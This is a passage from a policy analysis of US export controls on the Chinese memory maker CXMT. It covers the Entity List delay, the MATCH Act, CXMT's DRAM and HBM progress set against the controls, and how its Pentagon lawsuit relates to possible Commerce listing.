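CXMT was not on the Entity List in late November 2026, and it was still off the list at the start of December unless Commerce added it in the last days of November. Commerce added seven companies in a rule filed on 23 November, all in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

In December 2024 Commerce added 140 companies and other organisations to the Entity List. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) described the additions as part of a package against advanced chipmaking in China. Commerce left out CXMT despite interest in listing it, and gave no public reason. Part of the reason may have been that Japanese companies sell a lot of equipment to Chinese memory makers, and Washington wanted Tokyo's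 help with the wider controls.

An interagency committee then approved CXMT for the list in 2025, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026). The committee includes officials from Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. Commerce never published the decision, or similar decisions on more than 100 other companies, including the AI developer DeepSeek.

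Reuters' sources attributed the delay to trade diplomacy. They said Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions. China controls most of the supply of rare earths, which American carmakers, chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, so it can retaliate by restricting exports. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that trade policy was "overshadowing" a critical national security tool.

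The fear of retaliation had some basis. Two weeks after the Pentagon updated the 1260H list in June, China banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American companies. A ministry spokesperson called the ban a response to the Pentagon's list, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). Two of the ten, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are part of the American effort to rely less on Chinese rare earths. The Pentagon's list mostly restricts Pentagon contracts, so Beijing would probably react more strongly if the US cut off China's largest DRAM maker.

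The Chinese government did not publicly welcome the delay. According to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian repeated China's opposition to the Entity List and urged the United States to stop politicising trade. But an outside expert said the pause would be a positive signal for relations if the report was true. The presidents' visits in 2026 gave both governments a reason to avoid new disputes. But there is no public evidence that Washington promised Beijing it would keep CXMT off the list, and American officials could publish the listing at any time.

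The November additions ended a pause of more than a year, but it is still unclear whether Commerce will list Chinese companies again. Commerce said the seven companies it added posed a risk of diverting AI chips, and none of them is registered in China. That would fit a policy of targeting middlemen while sparing the large Chinese companies.

### What Congress and the administration may do next

The most important bill for CXMT is the MATCH Act, which has a version in each chamber.

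| Proposal | Effect on CXMT | Last known step |
|---|---|---|
| Entity listing | Suppliers would need a licence, normally refused, for anything under US export rules | Interagency approval in 2025; never published |
| MATCH Act, House | Immersion lithography barred from all of China; tight licensing of sales and servicing at CXMT's plants | Approved by a House committee on 22 April 2026 |
| MATCH Act, Senate | Similar | Introduced |
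| Import ban on Chinese memory | Loss of the US market | Requested by lawmakers in July and November 2026 |

According to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the bill would bar sales of the most essential equipment anywhere in China, including equipment for older chips. CXMT could no longer buy an immersion machine for a DDR4 line and then use it for something else. The bill also names every CXMT plant as a covered facility, along with those of Huawei, SMIC, YMTC and Hua Hong.

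Allies would have 150 days to show progress towards matching the American rules. If they failed, Commerce would have to impose controls on their companies directly, using its authority over foreign products that depend on American technology. Senator Andy Kim's office describes the effect on the named companies as "cutting off all foreign exports, servicing, and technical support" in a press release. The House version is slightly milder. As amended in committee, it called for licences with a presumption of denial for sales to key plants, and a separate licence requirement for servicing (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A presumption of denial is close to a ban, but the servicing clause gives officials more discretion.

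The House committee relaxed the bill's treatment of cryogenic etching machines, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. Tom's Hardware points out that existing rules already restrict these machines for advanced plants, so the change matters less to CXMT. The committee kept the limits on immersion lithography in full.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* stresses that if the bill became law, no future president could undo the controls alone. This may be the most serious part of the bill for CXMT, which has stayed off the Entity List because officials chose not to publish a decision. The MATCH Act would remove much of that discretion.

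The bill's prospects are uncertain. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), a legislative tracker, lists 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors and no action after the April committee vote. A House member drafted an amendment with much the same language in June, but its fate is unclear. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced.

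Lawmakers have also tried to restrict CXMT's sales. In July, a group of them asked Lutnick to ban imports of Chinese memory and persuade allies to do the same (Shilov, 2026, *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China*). They were alarmed that Apple and other American companies wanted to buy Chinese memory. An import ban would not deprive CXMT of any machines, and with memory so scarce, CXMT could sell the same chips elsewhere. The ban would hurt the company more once the shortage ended.

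The administration has been more willing to restrict AI chips than memory equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule published on 19 November, limits exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Its summary mentions no new limits on equipment for making memory. The rule could help CXMT a little, because Chinese AI companies that can't rent Nvidia processors abroad have more reason to buy processors from Huawei, which needs HBM.

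### CXMT's progress set beside the controls

The table compares when CXMT and one of the leaders first commercially produced or launched each type of memory. Most of the dates come from the companies' announcements.

| Memory | Early leader | CXMT | Gap | Main US controls by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR4 | Samsung, August 2013 | September 2019 | 6 years | None on DRAM plants generally |
| DDR5 | SK Hynix, October 2020 | December 2024 | 4 years | Equipment, from October 2022 |
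| HBM2 | Samsung, January 2016 | Small volumes planned by mid-2025 | About 9 years | Equipment and HBM, from December 2024 |
| HBM3E | SK Hynix, March 2024 | Probably November 2026 | Under 3 years | The same |

US equipment controls did not keep CXMT from advancing past their 18-nanometre threshold, whatever other effects they had. CXMT made DDR5 on a process of about 16 nanometres more than two years after the Commerce Department tried to stop sales of equipment for processes at 18 nanometres or below. Its lag in ordinary DRAM shrank from six years to four, and in September 2026 it announced mass production on another new DRAM platform.

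The HBM3E figure overstates CXMT's progress. One of Reuters' sources said the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, which went into mass production in June 2022. By that comparison, CXMT is more than four years behind. The launch date also doesn't reflect CXMT's low yield. One would expect equipment controls to affect cost and quality rather than the date of the first sale.

The dates also weaken part of the critics' case. China set up its national chip fund in 2014 and CXMT began in 2016, long before Washington restricted equipment for DRAM. CXMT started buying machines for HBM in the third quarter of 2024 and was developing HBM3E as early as that year. The HBM ban came in December 2024, so it did not create the programme. But American officials had signalled the ban for months, and earlier limits on AI processors had already given China a reason to want its own HBM. The ban probably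 better explains why CXMT is selling HBM3E despite such a low yield than why the company began developing it.

### Why the dates cannot settle it

CXMT could have caught up faster after 2022 for reasons unrelated to the controls. Followers can copy a product whose design problems others have already solved, and they can hire people who have done the work before. CXMT also made 77.6 billion yuan in half a year from a worldwide shortage, enough to pay for many wasted wafers. If it would have closed the gap even faster with EUV machines, the controls slowed it down while it was catching up, which the table can't show.

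CXMT's lag behind the leaders doesn't prove that the controls work, because advanced memory is difficult and expensive to make even without an export ban. Nanya, a Taiwanese DRAM maker, can buy equipment that CXMT can't, yet SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron earn practically all the world's HBM revenue.

The most useful comparison is with JHICC, another Chinese DRAM company founded in 2016. The US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in October 2018, before it had reached mass production. American suppliers withdrew their engineers, and the project stalled for years while CXMT began selling DDR4. This suggests that cutting a company off early and completely can do far more damage than controls that apply only above a technology threshold. The comparison is imperfect because JHICC also lost its Taiwanese partner and faced American criminal charges of stealing trade secrets. A judge acquitted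 it of those charges in 2024.

By contrast, Commerce listed YMTC in December 2022, when the company already had a working factory, and it has continued to make and improve flash memory. CXMT's position in 2026 is much more like YMTC's than JHICC's. Adding CXMT to the Entity List now would make its expansion slower and more expensive, but would probably not stop production.

A better test would compare CXMT's yield, cost per bit and number of new machines before and after each rule with those of a DRAM maker that faced no such rule. It would also separate the steps that depend on restricted equipment from those that don't. If CXMT improved quickly at assembling stacks but slowly at shrinking its cells, the equipment controls would be the likely cause. CXMT doesn't publish these figures by process step, and the available yield estimates don't reliably separate wafer yield from assembly yield.

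On the present evidence, supporters of the controls are probably right that CXMT would be further ahead with free access to equipment, and critics are probably right that it would have fewer HBM customers if Korean memory were available. Tighter equipment rules would slow CXMT further, but it would still gain customers from the lack of Korean memory.

### What the lawsuit and the HBM programme have to do with each other

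The news of CXMT's HBM3E production should not count in its lawsuit. It came out twelve weeks after the June relisting, and the judge has to review the evidence the Pentagon had when it made that decision. Producing fast memory chips is also not evidence that CXMT has ties to MIIT or SASAC.

Older documents about the programme could still matter. CXMT was developing HBM3E by 2024, so the Pentagon's file may contain material on it from before June. Proof that MIIT funded or helped direct the work would help the government, whatever type of memory CXMT was developing.

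In its next update of the list, the Pentagon could cite newer evidence, such as state support for CXMT's HBM or military use of the accelerators that contain it. Lawmakers have already tried this approach with Xiaomi, which won its case in 2021. In their December 2025 letter, Moolenaar and colleagues asked the Pentagon to list Xiaomi again, relying mainly on developments since the ruling, including a machine-learning study that a Xiaomi-affiliated researcher had written with staff of military hospitals. CXMT could likewise win on the June record and then be put back on the list for what it did afterwards.

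HBM3E matters more for export controls. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* argued that cutting China off from HBM would be a "devastating blow" to its AI ambitions. A Chinese company that can supply HBM in volume would undo much of that damage, so officials have a reason to restrict CXMT's access to equipment even if it has no military ties. If CXMT's yield rises in 2027, the pressure to list it will probably grow.

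Winning its lawsuit against the Pentagon would not protect CXMT from being added to the Entity List, because Commerce uses different criteria and does not have to show that a company is affiliated with MIIT. An Entity listing would also be harder to fight. Much of CXMT's current lawsuit depends on ordinary court review, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts Commerce's decisions from that review. CXMT could ask the interagency committee to remove it from the list, but the Defense Department has a seat on the committee, which has already approved the listing once.
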